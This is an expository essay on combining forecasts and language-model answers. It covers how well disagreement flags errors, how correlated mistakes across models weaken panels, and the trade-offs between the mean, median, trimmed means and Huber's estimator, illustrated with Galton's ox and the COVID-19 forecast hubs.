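An investor who only wants to avoid large errors could still use disagreement, although volatility is easier to measure. Disagreement does not help identify when the advisers are better than a no-change forecast, but this was a weak test because the advisers had no measurable skill. Their average error was 15.15 points, against 14.99 for the no-change forecast. Most of their forecasts were also close to zero, so their errors could not differ much from those of the no-change forecast.

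When Ramdowar scored the price direction that most advisers had chosen, high agreement did not improve accuracy, which was 53% when at least six of the seven advisers agreed and 54% otherwise. The mean forecast had the right direction more often with high agreement, 53% of the time compared with 44%, but that difference came from the use of the mean. When fewer advisers agree, the mean can have the opposite direction from most of their forecasts. For example, if five advisers predict a rise of 1% and two predict a fall of 6%, the mean is a fall of 1%.

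Ramdowar founded the company that develops the platform, but the result does little to promote it. The use of advisers from a single model family is a more serious limitation, because a panel from several companies might behave differently. The four forecast periods also overlapped, and Ramdowar planned the analysis after a first look at the data.

### Repeated answers from one language model

The easiest ensemble of language models to build is one model that answers the same question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The questions came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam, and AIME, a mathematics competition. Each model answered each question 50 times.

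The rank correlation between agreement (the share of runs that gave the most common answer) and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and was lowest for the largest model on GPQA. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs agreed on 77% of the GPQA results, but the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by just four percentage points. Agreement was a better guide for a smaller model that reasoned step by step, which had an error rate of 28% among high-agreement answers and 42% overall.

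Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options rather than the content of the questions. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them, and the smaller model's for 35%.

Current models are far more accurate than GPT-4.1, but disagreement among their answers does not necessarily flag their remaining errors any better. In a small follow-up with Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.7's repeated answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller Sonnet 4.6, but its high-agreement answers were wrong more often (36% compared with 20%).

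Running a model repeatedly is least useful for detecting errors it makes with confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined only answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. For these answers, agreement across ten runs detected errors little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The entropy of the model's output probabilities, which requires only one run, had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732.

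Asking a model how sure it is can also work better than repeating the question. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), agreement between an answer and three further answers had an AUROC of 0.765 for a DeepSeek model and 0.790 for a Claude Sonnet model, while stated confidence reached 0.920 and 0.959. All three further answers agreed with the original wrong answer in four of the nine DeepSeek errors that the study checked by hand, and in two of the eight Sonnet errors. But on 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that stated confidence was no more closely related to correctness than agreement was.

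Even where repetition works, a simple measure of it may be enough. Semantic entropy, a popular method, groups a model's answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares it with a simple measure of word overlap on trivia questions. Word overlap had the higher AUROC for one small model (0.836 against 0.691) and the lower for another (0.873 against 0.892). Each model got no more than 12 of the 200 questions right, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

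Agreement is more useful for deciding how many answers to collect. In a simulation with the same data, Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed cut the number of runs by 60% without raising the error rate.

### Asking a different model

Comparing a model with a second one may reveal mistakes that the first makes consistently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were according to another model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure flagged wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy.

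An even simpler check is whether the second model gives the same answer. On school mathematics problems, this check had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.728 for the semantic entropy of ten answers from the first model. But the comparison covers only pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate. In one pair, the first model solved 37% of the problems and the second solved 90%, and with a gap that large it is better to use the second model's answer than to check the first model's answer against it.

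One model can help flag another's wrong answers even if the two are similar in size, as long as their knowledge differs. Using Qwen-7B to flag OLMo-7B's wrong answers to MMLU questions gave an AUROC of 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing. But for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, which were almost equally accurate on a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was only 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to similar gaps in the two models' knowledge.

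Combining the two kinds of disagreement may therefore work best. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds disagreement between models to disagreement among one model's own answers. For a Mistral model answering questions about a text, this raised the AUROC from 0.458 to 0.819. For a Llama model on ambiguous questions, the AUROC barely changed, going from 0.764 to 0.753.

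### How often language models make the same mistakes

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues examined 349 models on a different set of questions, most of which had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for models with the same developer or architecture.

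Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of agreement that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will agree at least that often. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones, and it rose as models became more capable.

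More recent studies measured how often whole panels fail. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%.

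Even the average correlation between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all members fail at once.

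Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the tests, since a wrong answer key makes every good model look wrong in the same way. Ding found a few GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled.

For two models that judge whether claims are true, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

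chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose each of two models accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With an error correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Choosing a less similar partner, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate model can therefore be a better checker than a less similar one.

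Experiments on 15 openly available models support the same conclusion. When the researchers used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

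A logical check can find some of these shared errors without labelled data. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", each has accepted a false claim. This doesn't contradict Afrin and Shihab's proof, because the check uses outside information, namely that exactly one of the two claims is true. Gorbett and colleagues used this check to prove that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

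### Why the threshold depends on the size of the panel

A larger panel is more likely to include someone who disagrees, even when its majority is more reliable. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work this out for yes/no questions. If K independent members are each right with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is

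pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ.

If ten members answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 90% of the time, the chance that they all agree is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰, or about 35%. The table gives results for other ensemble sizes, with a coin flip deciding ties.

| Members | All agree | At least two on each side | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 0% | 97.2% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% | 99.9% |
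| 20 | 12% | 61% | over 99.99% |

A rule that sends a case to a person whenever the members don't all agree would flag 27% of cases with three members and 88% with twenty. Measuring disagreement between numerical predictions by their range has the same problem, because the range also grows with the number of members. With independent, normally distributed errors, it averages 2.3 standard deviations for five members and 3.7 for twenty.

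Using the share of dissenting votes instead only partly solves this. If members are independent and equally accurate, the reliability of the majority depends on its lead in votes, not its share. For example, if each member is right 70% of the time, majorities of 8 to 6 and 2 to 0 both have an 84.5% chance of being right, although 43% of members dissent in the first case and none in the second.

In this simple model, the majority can be reliable even when the vote is close. If ten members are each right 90% of the time, a 6–4 majority is right with probability 98.8%. But such a vote should occur on only about 1% of questions. If it occurs much more often, some questions are probably harder than others, and the majority is less reliable on the harder ones than the calculation suggests. Much of the value of disagreement as a flag comes from these differences in difficulty.

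The votes cannot show whether a question is so misleading that most members get it wrong. Members that are right only 10% of the time on some question will agree as often as members that are right 90% of the time. Agreement is even less reassuring when members' errors are correlated. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated panels split less often than independent ones, so a disagreement threshold chosen for independent members would flag too few of their errors. Anyone who adds members to an ensemble, or replaces one with a model more like the others, therefore needs to reset the threshold using cases with known answers.

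## How does the median resist outliers, and what does that cost?

One faulty forecast can drag the mean far from the other members but hardly moves the median. The two rules react so differently because they minimise different distances to the members, as the textbook chapter *Robust estimators* explains. The mean is the number m with the smallest sum of squared distances,

Σ (xᵢ − m)²,

and the median is the number with the smallest sum of plain distances,

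Σ |xᵢ − m|.

For the original forecasts of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 54, the squared distances from the mean of 20 add up to 1,450, and those from the median of 12 add up to 1,770. The unsquared distances add up to 68 from the mean and 46 from the median.

Setting the derivative of the first sum to zero gives Σ (xᵢ − m) = 0, so the distances above and below the mean must balance. The fifth forecast is 34 above the mean, and the other four are 10, 9, 8 and 7 below it, which also add up to 34. A forecast twice as far from the mean has twice the pull on it. With five members, each extra patient in one forecast raises the mean by 0.2, however large that forecast already is.

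With plain distances, only the number of members on each side of m matters. A small step up reduces m's distance to every member above it and increases its distance to every member below it by the same amount, so the sum of distances falls as long as more members are above than below. At 12 there are two members on each side, and a step in either direction increases the sum. The fifth model counts as one member above 12 whether it predicts 13 or 5,400.

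### How many faulty members each rule can tolerate

The mean's breakdown point is 1/n, because one faulty member can move it without limit. A trimmed mean that drops the k highest and k lowest predictions has a breakdown point of (k + 1)/n, because it discards k faulty predictions at one end but not k + 1. The median's breakdown point is 1/2 if n is even and slightly more if n is odd.

| Members | Faulty members needed to break the mean | Trimmed mean, one dropped from each end | Median |
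|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A fourth member gives the median no extra protection, because if two of the four forecasts are 5,400, the median is halfway between a sound forecast and a faulty one. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) point out in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* that published breakdown points can differ by one member, because many texts give the largest share of faulty members that a rule survives rather than the smallest share that breaks it. For five members, that makes the figures 0 for the mean and 40% for the median, instead of 20% and 60%.

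While fewer than half of the members are faulty, the median stays within the range of the sound members' predictions. This is a stronger property than the breakdown point, which only shows whether the answer stays finite. Jiang (2026) gives a short proof in *Median Temporal Ensembling*. Suppose that q of M members are faulty, with q less than half of M, and that the predictions are sorted from lowest to highest. Any prediction below the lowest sound one must come from a faulty member, so there are at most q such predictions. The prediction in place q + 1 is therefore at least as high as the lowest sound one. By the same argument from the top, the prediction in place M − q is no higher than the highest sound one. The median lies between these two places, so it lies within the sound range.

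Faulty members can still push the median to the edge of the range of sound forecasts. If the fourth and fifth hospital models both predicted 5,400, the sound forecasts would be 10, 11 and 12, and the median would be 12.

Jiang tested this on simulated robot arms that keep replanning their movements, so seven or eight overlapping plans usually cover each moment. The standard method averages the plans, giving slightly more weight to recent ones. Jiang corrupted the camera images behind some of the plans and checked 53,704 time steps at which at least one plan, but fewer than half, came from a corrupted image. The median never left the range of the uncorrupted plans, while the mean left it at 81% to 93% of these steps. When exactly half of the plans were corrupt, which the proof doesn't cover, the median left the range at 71% to 84% of the steps.

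The robot can still fail when the median stays within the range of the sound plans. In another test, two of every seven plans came from blank camera images. The robot's success rate at moving a can fell from 100% to 51% with the mean and to 69% with the median.

### The price when every member is sound

The median uses the order of the predictions and discards most of the information in the distances between them. If the members' errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, that information is useful and the mean is the best rule. Park and colleagues measured the difference between the two rules by simulating ten million ensembles of each size. The table shows their results for members with an error variance of 1. Efficiency is the variance of the best rule, here the mean, divided by the variance of the median.

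| Members | Variance of the mean's error | Variance of the median's error | Efficiency of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.449 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.298 | 84% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.287 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 72% |
| Very many (n) | 1/n | 1.57/n | 64% |

The median of five such members is about as accurate as the mean of three and a half. Ensembles with an even number of members do better for their size because the median averages the middle two predictions. Adding a fifth member to four therefore hardly improves the median's accuracy, but it raises the number of faulty members the median can tolerate from one to two.

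The figure of 1.57 comes from a formula that also shows what the median's accuracy depends on. Koguchi and Koriyama (2026), in *Voting-Based Pitch Estimation with Temporal and Frequential Alignment and Correlation Aware Selection*, derive it for programs that measure the pitch of a sound. By definition, half of the predictions are below the median. The share below the true value is also close to half, but chance typically makes it too high or too low by about 1/(2√n). The median is therefore some distance from the true value, and that distance is larger where predictions are sparse. If h is the probability density of the errors at zero, the distance is typically about 1/(2h√n), so for independent errors

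variance of the median's error ≈ 1/(4nh²).

For normal errors with a variance of 1, h = 1/√(2π), and the formula gives the median a variance of π/(2n), or about 1.57/n. The formula depends on the errors only through their density around zero. Very large errors therefore affect the median's variance only by leaving fewer errors near zero, but they can dominate the variance of the mean.

The median loses less accuracy relative to the mean when members' errors are correlated. Neither rule reduces the error that all members share, so the median is less accurate only on the part specific to each member. Suppose five members have normal errors with a variance of 1, half of it shared, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The mean's error then has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.200 = 0.60, and the median's has a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.287 = 0.64. The median's variance is 7% higher than the mean's, compared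 with 43% higher for independent members. With a correlation of 0.9, it is only 1% higher. Choosing the median for an ensemble of very similar models therefore loses little accuracy, but it can also gain little unless one of the models sometimes fails on its own.

### When a few errors are much larger

Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution exactly. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports on medical, industrial and scientific data and concluded that 5% to 10% of values are usually wrong. Those values were measurements, so the share of bad predictions in an ensemble could be higher or lower.

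The statistician John Tukey studied the effect of such errors in 1960 with a simple model, the contaminated normal distribution. Most errors have a standard deviation of 1, but a share e of them come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of k. The variance of a single error is then

(1 − e) × 1 + e × k² = 1 + e(k² − 1),

and dividing by n gives the variance of the mean's error. For the median we need the density at zero. Spreading errors k times as widely divides their density there by k, so h = (1 − e + e/k)/√(2π). Putting this into the formula for the median and dividing one variance by the other gives

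variance of mean ÷ variance of median = (2/π) × (1 + e(k² − 1)) × (1 − e + e/k)².

The median is more accurate when this ratio is above 1. With e = 0.1 and k = 3, the ratio is 0.637 × 1.8 × 0.871, or almost exactly 1. With e = 0.05 and k = 10, it is 0.637 × 5.95 × 0.912, or about 3.5.

| Share of wide errors (e) | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
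| 5% | 0.83 | 1.29 | 3.45 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.83 | 5.75 |

The size of the bad errors matters more than their number, because the mean's variance grows with k², where k is how many times wider the bad errors' distribution is than the rest. The median is better than the mean if one error in a hundred comes from a distribution ten times as wide, but the mean is better if one in twenty comes from a distribution three times as wide.

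This formula is for large ensembles. Even with no wide errors, the true ratio is 0.74 for three members and 0.70 for five, while the formula gives 0.64. Small ensembles also vary more from one input to the next. With five members and e = 5%, all five errors come from the narrow distribution on 77% of inputs, and the mean is the better rule there. The median's advantage comes entirely from the other 23%. On about 0.1% of inputs, at least three of the five errors come from the wide distribution, and the median can be far off too. With three members, this can happen when at least two errors come from the wide distribution, which has a 0.7% chance.

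The formula also assumes that wide errors occur independently. If 5% of days are so unusual that every model fails on them, the median offers no protection on those days.

In experiments, too, the rules tend to differ only when some errors are extreme. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) compares ways of combining repeated noisy measurements while a program searches for the minimum of a function. The mean, the median and two other robust rules did about equally well with normal noise, and the differences were still modest when the noise had somewhat heavier tails. With Cauchy noise, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, all three robust rules solved substantially more problems than the mean. Their advantage was largest when some measurements failed outright and the program took a fixed number of measurements.

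Cauchy noise is an extreme case because averaging does not reduce it at all. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, note that the mean of any number of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error. Averaging a thousand members would therefore be no better than using one, whereas the median would still improve as members were added.

A single imprecise member can have a similar effect. *FORUM* (2026) combines models that draw a box around the object described in a text. When the models were about equally precise, the rule for combining their boxes hardly mattered. Adding a model that drew loose boxes made averaging do very badly on a strict test of position, but it didn't affect the results of choosing the box that overlapped most with the others.

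### Where the median fails

The median doesn't protect against errors when most members are wrong in the same direction. Suppose three of the hospital models don't account for a public holiday and predict 10, 11 and 12 patients, while the other two account for it and predict 20 and 21. If 20 patients arrive, the median of 12 is off by 8, while the mean of 14.8 is off by 5.2.

An error that all the ensemble members share shifts the median as much as it shifts the mean. Jiang proves that this holds for any rule whose answer rises by 5 whenever every prediction rises by 5, which includes every trimmed mean.

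Offsets that differ between members are easier to handle, because one can estimate and subtract them before taking the median. Koguchi and Koriyama did this for nine pitch-measuring programs, some of which gave slightly high or low readings or ran slightly ahead of the others. They aligned each program with a reference program, so they did not need to know the true pitch. With both frequency and timing corrected, the median was within 5 cents (a twentieth of a semitone) of the true pitch 29% of the time, compared with 19% with only timing corrected. At a tolerance of 50 cents, the frequency correction made no difference. One of the nine programs also supplied the "true" pitch for some of the recordings, which may have made the results look better than they were.

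Skewed errors are a less obvious problem for the median. Suppose ten models estimate the average yearly flood damage in a town, each by simulating a handful of years. Nine simulate no flood and estimate zero, and the tenth simulates one and estimates €10 million. If the true average is €1 million, the mean is exactly right and the median is zero. With more models of the same kind, the mean would tend to settle near the true average, but the median would stay at zero. The outlying estimate is much too high, but it is the only one that includes any flood damage. Hampel similarly points out that a rule limiting the influence of the few very high incomes gives the wrong average income, because those incomes are real.

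The median also limits the influence of one member that is right when the others are wrong. Without the fifth hospital model, the forecasts have a mean and median of 11.5. Adding its forecast of 54 raises the mean to 20 but the median only to 12. If the fifth model is right about an outbreak, the median discards nearly all of its information.

### What each rule guarantees

The guarantee that the mean never does worse than the members do on average is not limited to squared errors. A loss function, which gives the penalty for each possible prediction, is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The squared error and the absolute error are both convex. For any convex loss L, as Mattei and Garreau explain,

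L(x̄) ≤ average of L(xᵢ).

The median can have a larger error than the average member. Suppose three members predict 0, 0 and 1, and the true value is 1. The members' average absolute error is 2/3. The mean prediction is 1/3, so its error is also 2/3, but the median is 0, so its error is 1.

However, the median has its own guarantee. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) proves that the median of three predictions is never further from the truth than the worse of any two of them, because it lies between those two or equals one of them. Applied to the two most accurate members, this means the median is never worse than the second best. The argument extends to any odd number of members, so the median's absolute error is never larger than the median of the members' absolute errors. With five members, for example, the three best are a majority, so the median lies within their range and cannot be further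 from the truth than the third best.

The median's error is therefore always less than twice the members' average error, unless both are zero. With five members, at least three have errors as large as the median's or larger, so the average error is at least three-fifths of the median's. With three members it is at least two-thirds, and in the example of 0, 0 and 1 it is exactly two-thirds.

Which guarantee is tighter depends on which members are wrong. If the fifth hospital model predicts 5,400 patients and 14 arrive, the mean's error can be no larger than the members' average error, which is about 1,079, and it is actually 1,075. The median's error can be no larger than 3, and it is actually 2. But if the fifth model predicts 54 patients and 40 arrive, the mean has the lower limit, at 25.6 compared with 28 for the median.

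Mattei and Garreau also prove that if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, adding members never makes the mean worse on average. Adding a copy of an existing member breaks interchangeability. If two models are independent and equally good, adding a duplicate of the first makes the mean worse because it gives that model's errors double weight.

The number of wrong answers is not a convex loss, so averaging more members does not necessarily reduce it. Mattei and Garreau averaged more and more runs of a neural network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on those it would get wrong, so there was no clear trend overall. The same holds for majority votes, and therefore for the median on yes/no questions. Adding members makes the answer more consistent, whether or not it is correct.

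### Trimmed means, winsorized means and Huber's estimator

Several rules limit the influence of outliers while adding less variance than the median does. The simplest is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest predictions and averages the rest. For five members with independent normal errors, each with variance 1, standard tables of ordered normal values give a variance of 0.227 for the mean of the middle three, compared with 0.200 for the full mean and 0.287 for the median. This trimmed mean can still tolerate one faulty member. In large ensembles, dropping 10% from each end raises the variance by only about 6%.

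Dropping a prediction does not remove its influence entirely. If the fifth hospital model predicts 54, the trimmed mean drops 10 and 54 and averages 11, 12 and 13, which gives 12. If it predicts 2 instead, the trimmed mean drops 2 and 13 and averages 10, 11 and 12, which gives 11. The fifth prediction still affects the result because it determines whether 10 or 13 is dropped with it.

Tukey expected the winsorized mean to be better than the trimmed mean, since it reduces the influence of outliers without discarding them. But trimming turned out to do exactly what he had wanted winsorizing to do, as Huber (2002) recounts in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*. For five members with normal errors, the two rules have almost the same variance, which is 0.226 for the winsorized mean.

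Huber's estimator treats nearby members as the mean does and distant ones as the median does. It minimises a sum of penalties that grow with the square of the distance up to a limit c and linearly beyond it, so a member farther away than c has no more influence than one at distance c. For the hospital forecasts with c = 3, the answer is 12.25. The fifth forecast counts as if it were 3 above the answer, at 15.25, and the average of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15.25 is 12.25. The answer equals the median, 12, for any c up to 2, rises to 14 at c = 10, and equals the mean, 20, for any c of 34 or more.

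In practice, c should depend on how widely the sound members differ. A common choice is 1.5 times a robust estimate of the standard deviation, such as the median absolute deviation multiplied by 1.48, a factor that makes it match the standard deviation for normal errors. The hospital forecasts have a median absolute deviation of 1, so c is about 2.2. The table uses this method for Huber's estimator, and its trimmed and winsorized means drop or replace 20% of the members at each end.

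| Rule | 10, 11, 12, 13, 54 | 10, 11, 12, 16, 54 | 10, 11, 12, 5,400, 5,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 20.6 | 2,166.6 |
| Winsorized mean | 12 | 13.2 | 2,166.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 12 | 13 | 1,807.7 |
| Huber's estimator | 12.1 | 13.4 | 14.0 |
| Median | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With two faulty models, the trimmed and winsorized means break down but Huber's estimator does not. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proves that estimators of this type have a breakdown point of one half, like the median. However, their estimates can fall outside the range of the sound forecasts. In the last column, the sound forecasts are between 10 and 12, but Huber's estimator gives 14. For normal errors in large samples, Huber's estimator is about 95% as efficient as the mean, compared with 64% for the median.

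These rules also do well when only a few errors are large. Hampel reports that, for the contaminated normal with k = 3, a trimmed mean that drops 6% from each end is at least about 95% efficient for any share of wide errors up to 10%. The mean's efficiency falls to about 70% when the share reaches 10%. At that share, the median is no better than the mean, and the trimmed mean is better than both.

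The drawback is that someone must decide how much to trim. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove that the trimmed mean is close to the best possible rule when an adversary has corrupted some of the values. But the number of values to drop depends on the share that are corrupted, which is rarely known. Their rule also adds a safety margin, so for 95% confidence it drops at least five values from each end, which would remove all the values in an ensemble of ten. Methods that choose the amount of trimming from the data need stronger assumptions, such as symmetric errors.

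Hampel compares the rules on a data set that textbooks had long used as an example of normally distributed data. It records how much longer each of ten patients slept with one drug than with another. Nine of the differences are between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median is 1.30, and the trimmed means and a version of Huber's estimator are between 1.33 and 1.40. The 95% confidence interval for the 20% trimmed mean is about half as long as the mean's. The robust rules all give similar answers here, so using one of them instead of the mean matters more than which one is used.

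Huber considers it foolish to insist on a breakdown point near 50% in every case, and equally foolish to accept one below 5% without thinking. He also passes on Tukey's advice to routinely use both a classical and a robust method, and to think hard when the results differ enough to matter. The hospital's mean and median differ by eight patients, so someone should find out why the fifth model predicts 54.

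## When has the median beaten the average in epidemic and economic forecasting?

Whether the median beats the mean depends on how the members' errors are distributed, which only a record of past forecasts can show. The best-known early record, Galton's set of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox, supports the median less well than Galton believed. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the ox's weight as 1,198 pounds and the median guess as 1,207. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked these figures against Galton's papers and corrected the weight to 1,197 pounds and the median to 1,208, so the median was 11 pounds too high rather than nine. The mean guess was exactly right, at 1,197 pounds.

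Two weeks after Galton's article appeared, R. H. Hooker, a reader of *Nature*, estimated the mean from Galton's published table and pointed out that it was closer to the ox's weight than the median was. Galton replied with the correct mean but did not comment on its being closer. He had argued for the median on the basis of voting rather than accuracy, because a majority of the competitors would think any other figure too high or too low. The uncorrected numbers still circulate, for example in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026).

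The mean did better because the guesses were skewed. Galton noticed that the lower half was more spread out than the upper half. The very low guesses pulled the mean 11 pounds below the median, to what happened to be the true weight. Wallis notes that trimming would have made the result worse, because it moves the mean towards the median. The guesses also had heavy tails, which usually favours the median, but here the skew mattered more.

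It was partly luck that the mean matched the ox's weight exactly. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically vary by about 2 pounds (62/√787) from one crowd to the next. The 11-pound gap between the mean and the median is too large to be chance, but it does not show which is better in general, because the same guesses about a 1,208-pound ox would have made the median exactly right.

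Studies of economic forecasts have not established whether the mean or the median is better either. Of those that Wang and colleagues review, Stock and Watson (2004) favoured the mean, Agnew (1985) the median and McNees (1992) neither. One likely reason is that professional economists use much the same statistics and rarely publish absurd forecasts, and without outliers the mean and median are similar.

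Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, found that trimmed and winsorized means, which are compromises between the mean and the median, were slightly more accurate than the mean and made large errors less likely. They suggest trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15% to 45%, and doing more of either when the forecasts vary more.

In the M4 competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, a median of four simple models came sixth for single-number forecasts, and an equally weighted average came third for yearly data. Wang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that simple rules remain competitive, but the two entries combined different models, so we can't tell from their ranks whether the median or the average is better.

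### Forecasts given as quantiles

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, with dozens of models that sometimes failed badly. In April 2020 the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting weekly forecasts from teams in universities, government and industry. The teams predicted reported deaths, and later cases, for each of the next four weeks. The hub combined their forecasts into an ensemble, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official forecasts.

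Each team submitted a set of quantiles instead of a single number. A model's 90% quantile is the value it gives the outcome a 90% chance of falling at or below. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are the ends of a 95% interval. Forecasts of deaths had 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, and US forecasts of cases had seven. The hub combined the forecasts one quantile level at a time, so the ensemble's 90% quantile was the mean (later, the median) of the members' 90% quantiles.

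The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the weighted interval score. If y is the outcome and q is the quantile at level τ, the penalty for that quantile is

2τ(y − q) if y is above q, and 2(1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

The score is the average penalty over all the quantiles, and lower is better. Suppose a hospital model's 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for tomorrow's admissions are 8, 12 and 20. If 14 patients arrive, the penalties are 1.2, 2 and 1.2, and the score is about 1.5. If 40 arrive, the penalties are 6.4, 28 and 36, and the score is about 23.5. A more cautious model with quantiles of 4, 12 and 30 would score 2.4 if 14 arrive and 17.7 if 40 arrive. The score penalises wide intervals, but it penalises narrow ones more heavily when the outcome is far outside them. If a forecast gives only the 50% quantile, the score is the absolute error.

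### Why the hubs changed to the median

At first the US hub used the mean and removed outlying forecasts by eye. *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) reports that this visual check ended in the last week of July 2020, when the hub changed to the median. Automatic checks continued to reject impossible forecasts, such as more deaths than a state had residents.

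*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiments behind the hub's decisions. Outlying forecasts came from software errors, wrong assumptions and models that could not handle faulty data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large spike in deaths, which a revision a week later spread over earlier dates. The forecasts that two models made from the original figures differed by orders of magnitude.

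Ray and colleagues compared the mean and the median on forecasts from July 2020 to April 2021, then, without changing their methods, tested them on new forecasts until March 2022. In most comparisons the median had the better average score and the better worst-case score, often by a large margin. The two scored about the same in most weeks, and the difference came from occasional serious failures of the mean, usually when one model's forecast was extreme. The contaminated normal distribution produces the same pattern.

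The median was less well calibrated than the mean for cases. Outcomes fall at or below the 90% quantile of a well-calibrated forecast 90% of the time, and similarly for the other levels. The ensembles' forecasts of cases tended to be too low, and the median's were lower than the mean's. This is probably because case counts cannot fall below zero but can grow exponentially, so the most extreme forecasts tend to be high ones, which raise the mean more than the median. For deaths, neither the median nor the mean was consistently better calibrated.

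The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which covered 32 countries, made the same change a year later. It used the mean from March 2021 and switched to the median on 26 July, because a few highly anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) later applied both rules to a full year of forecasts. The table shows each rule's score divided by that of a baseline forecast, which assumes that the latest weekly count will continue, with growing uncertainty. Values below 1 are better than the baseline.

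| Weeks ahead | Cases, mean | Cases, median | Deaths, mean | Deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.81 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
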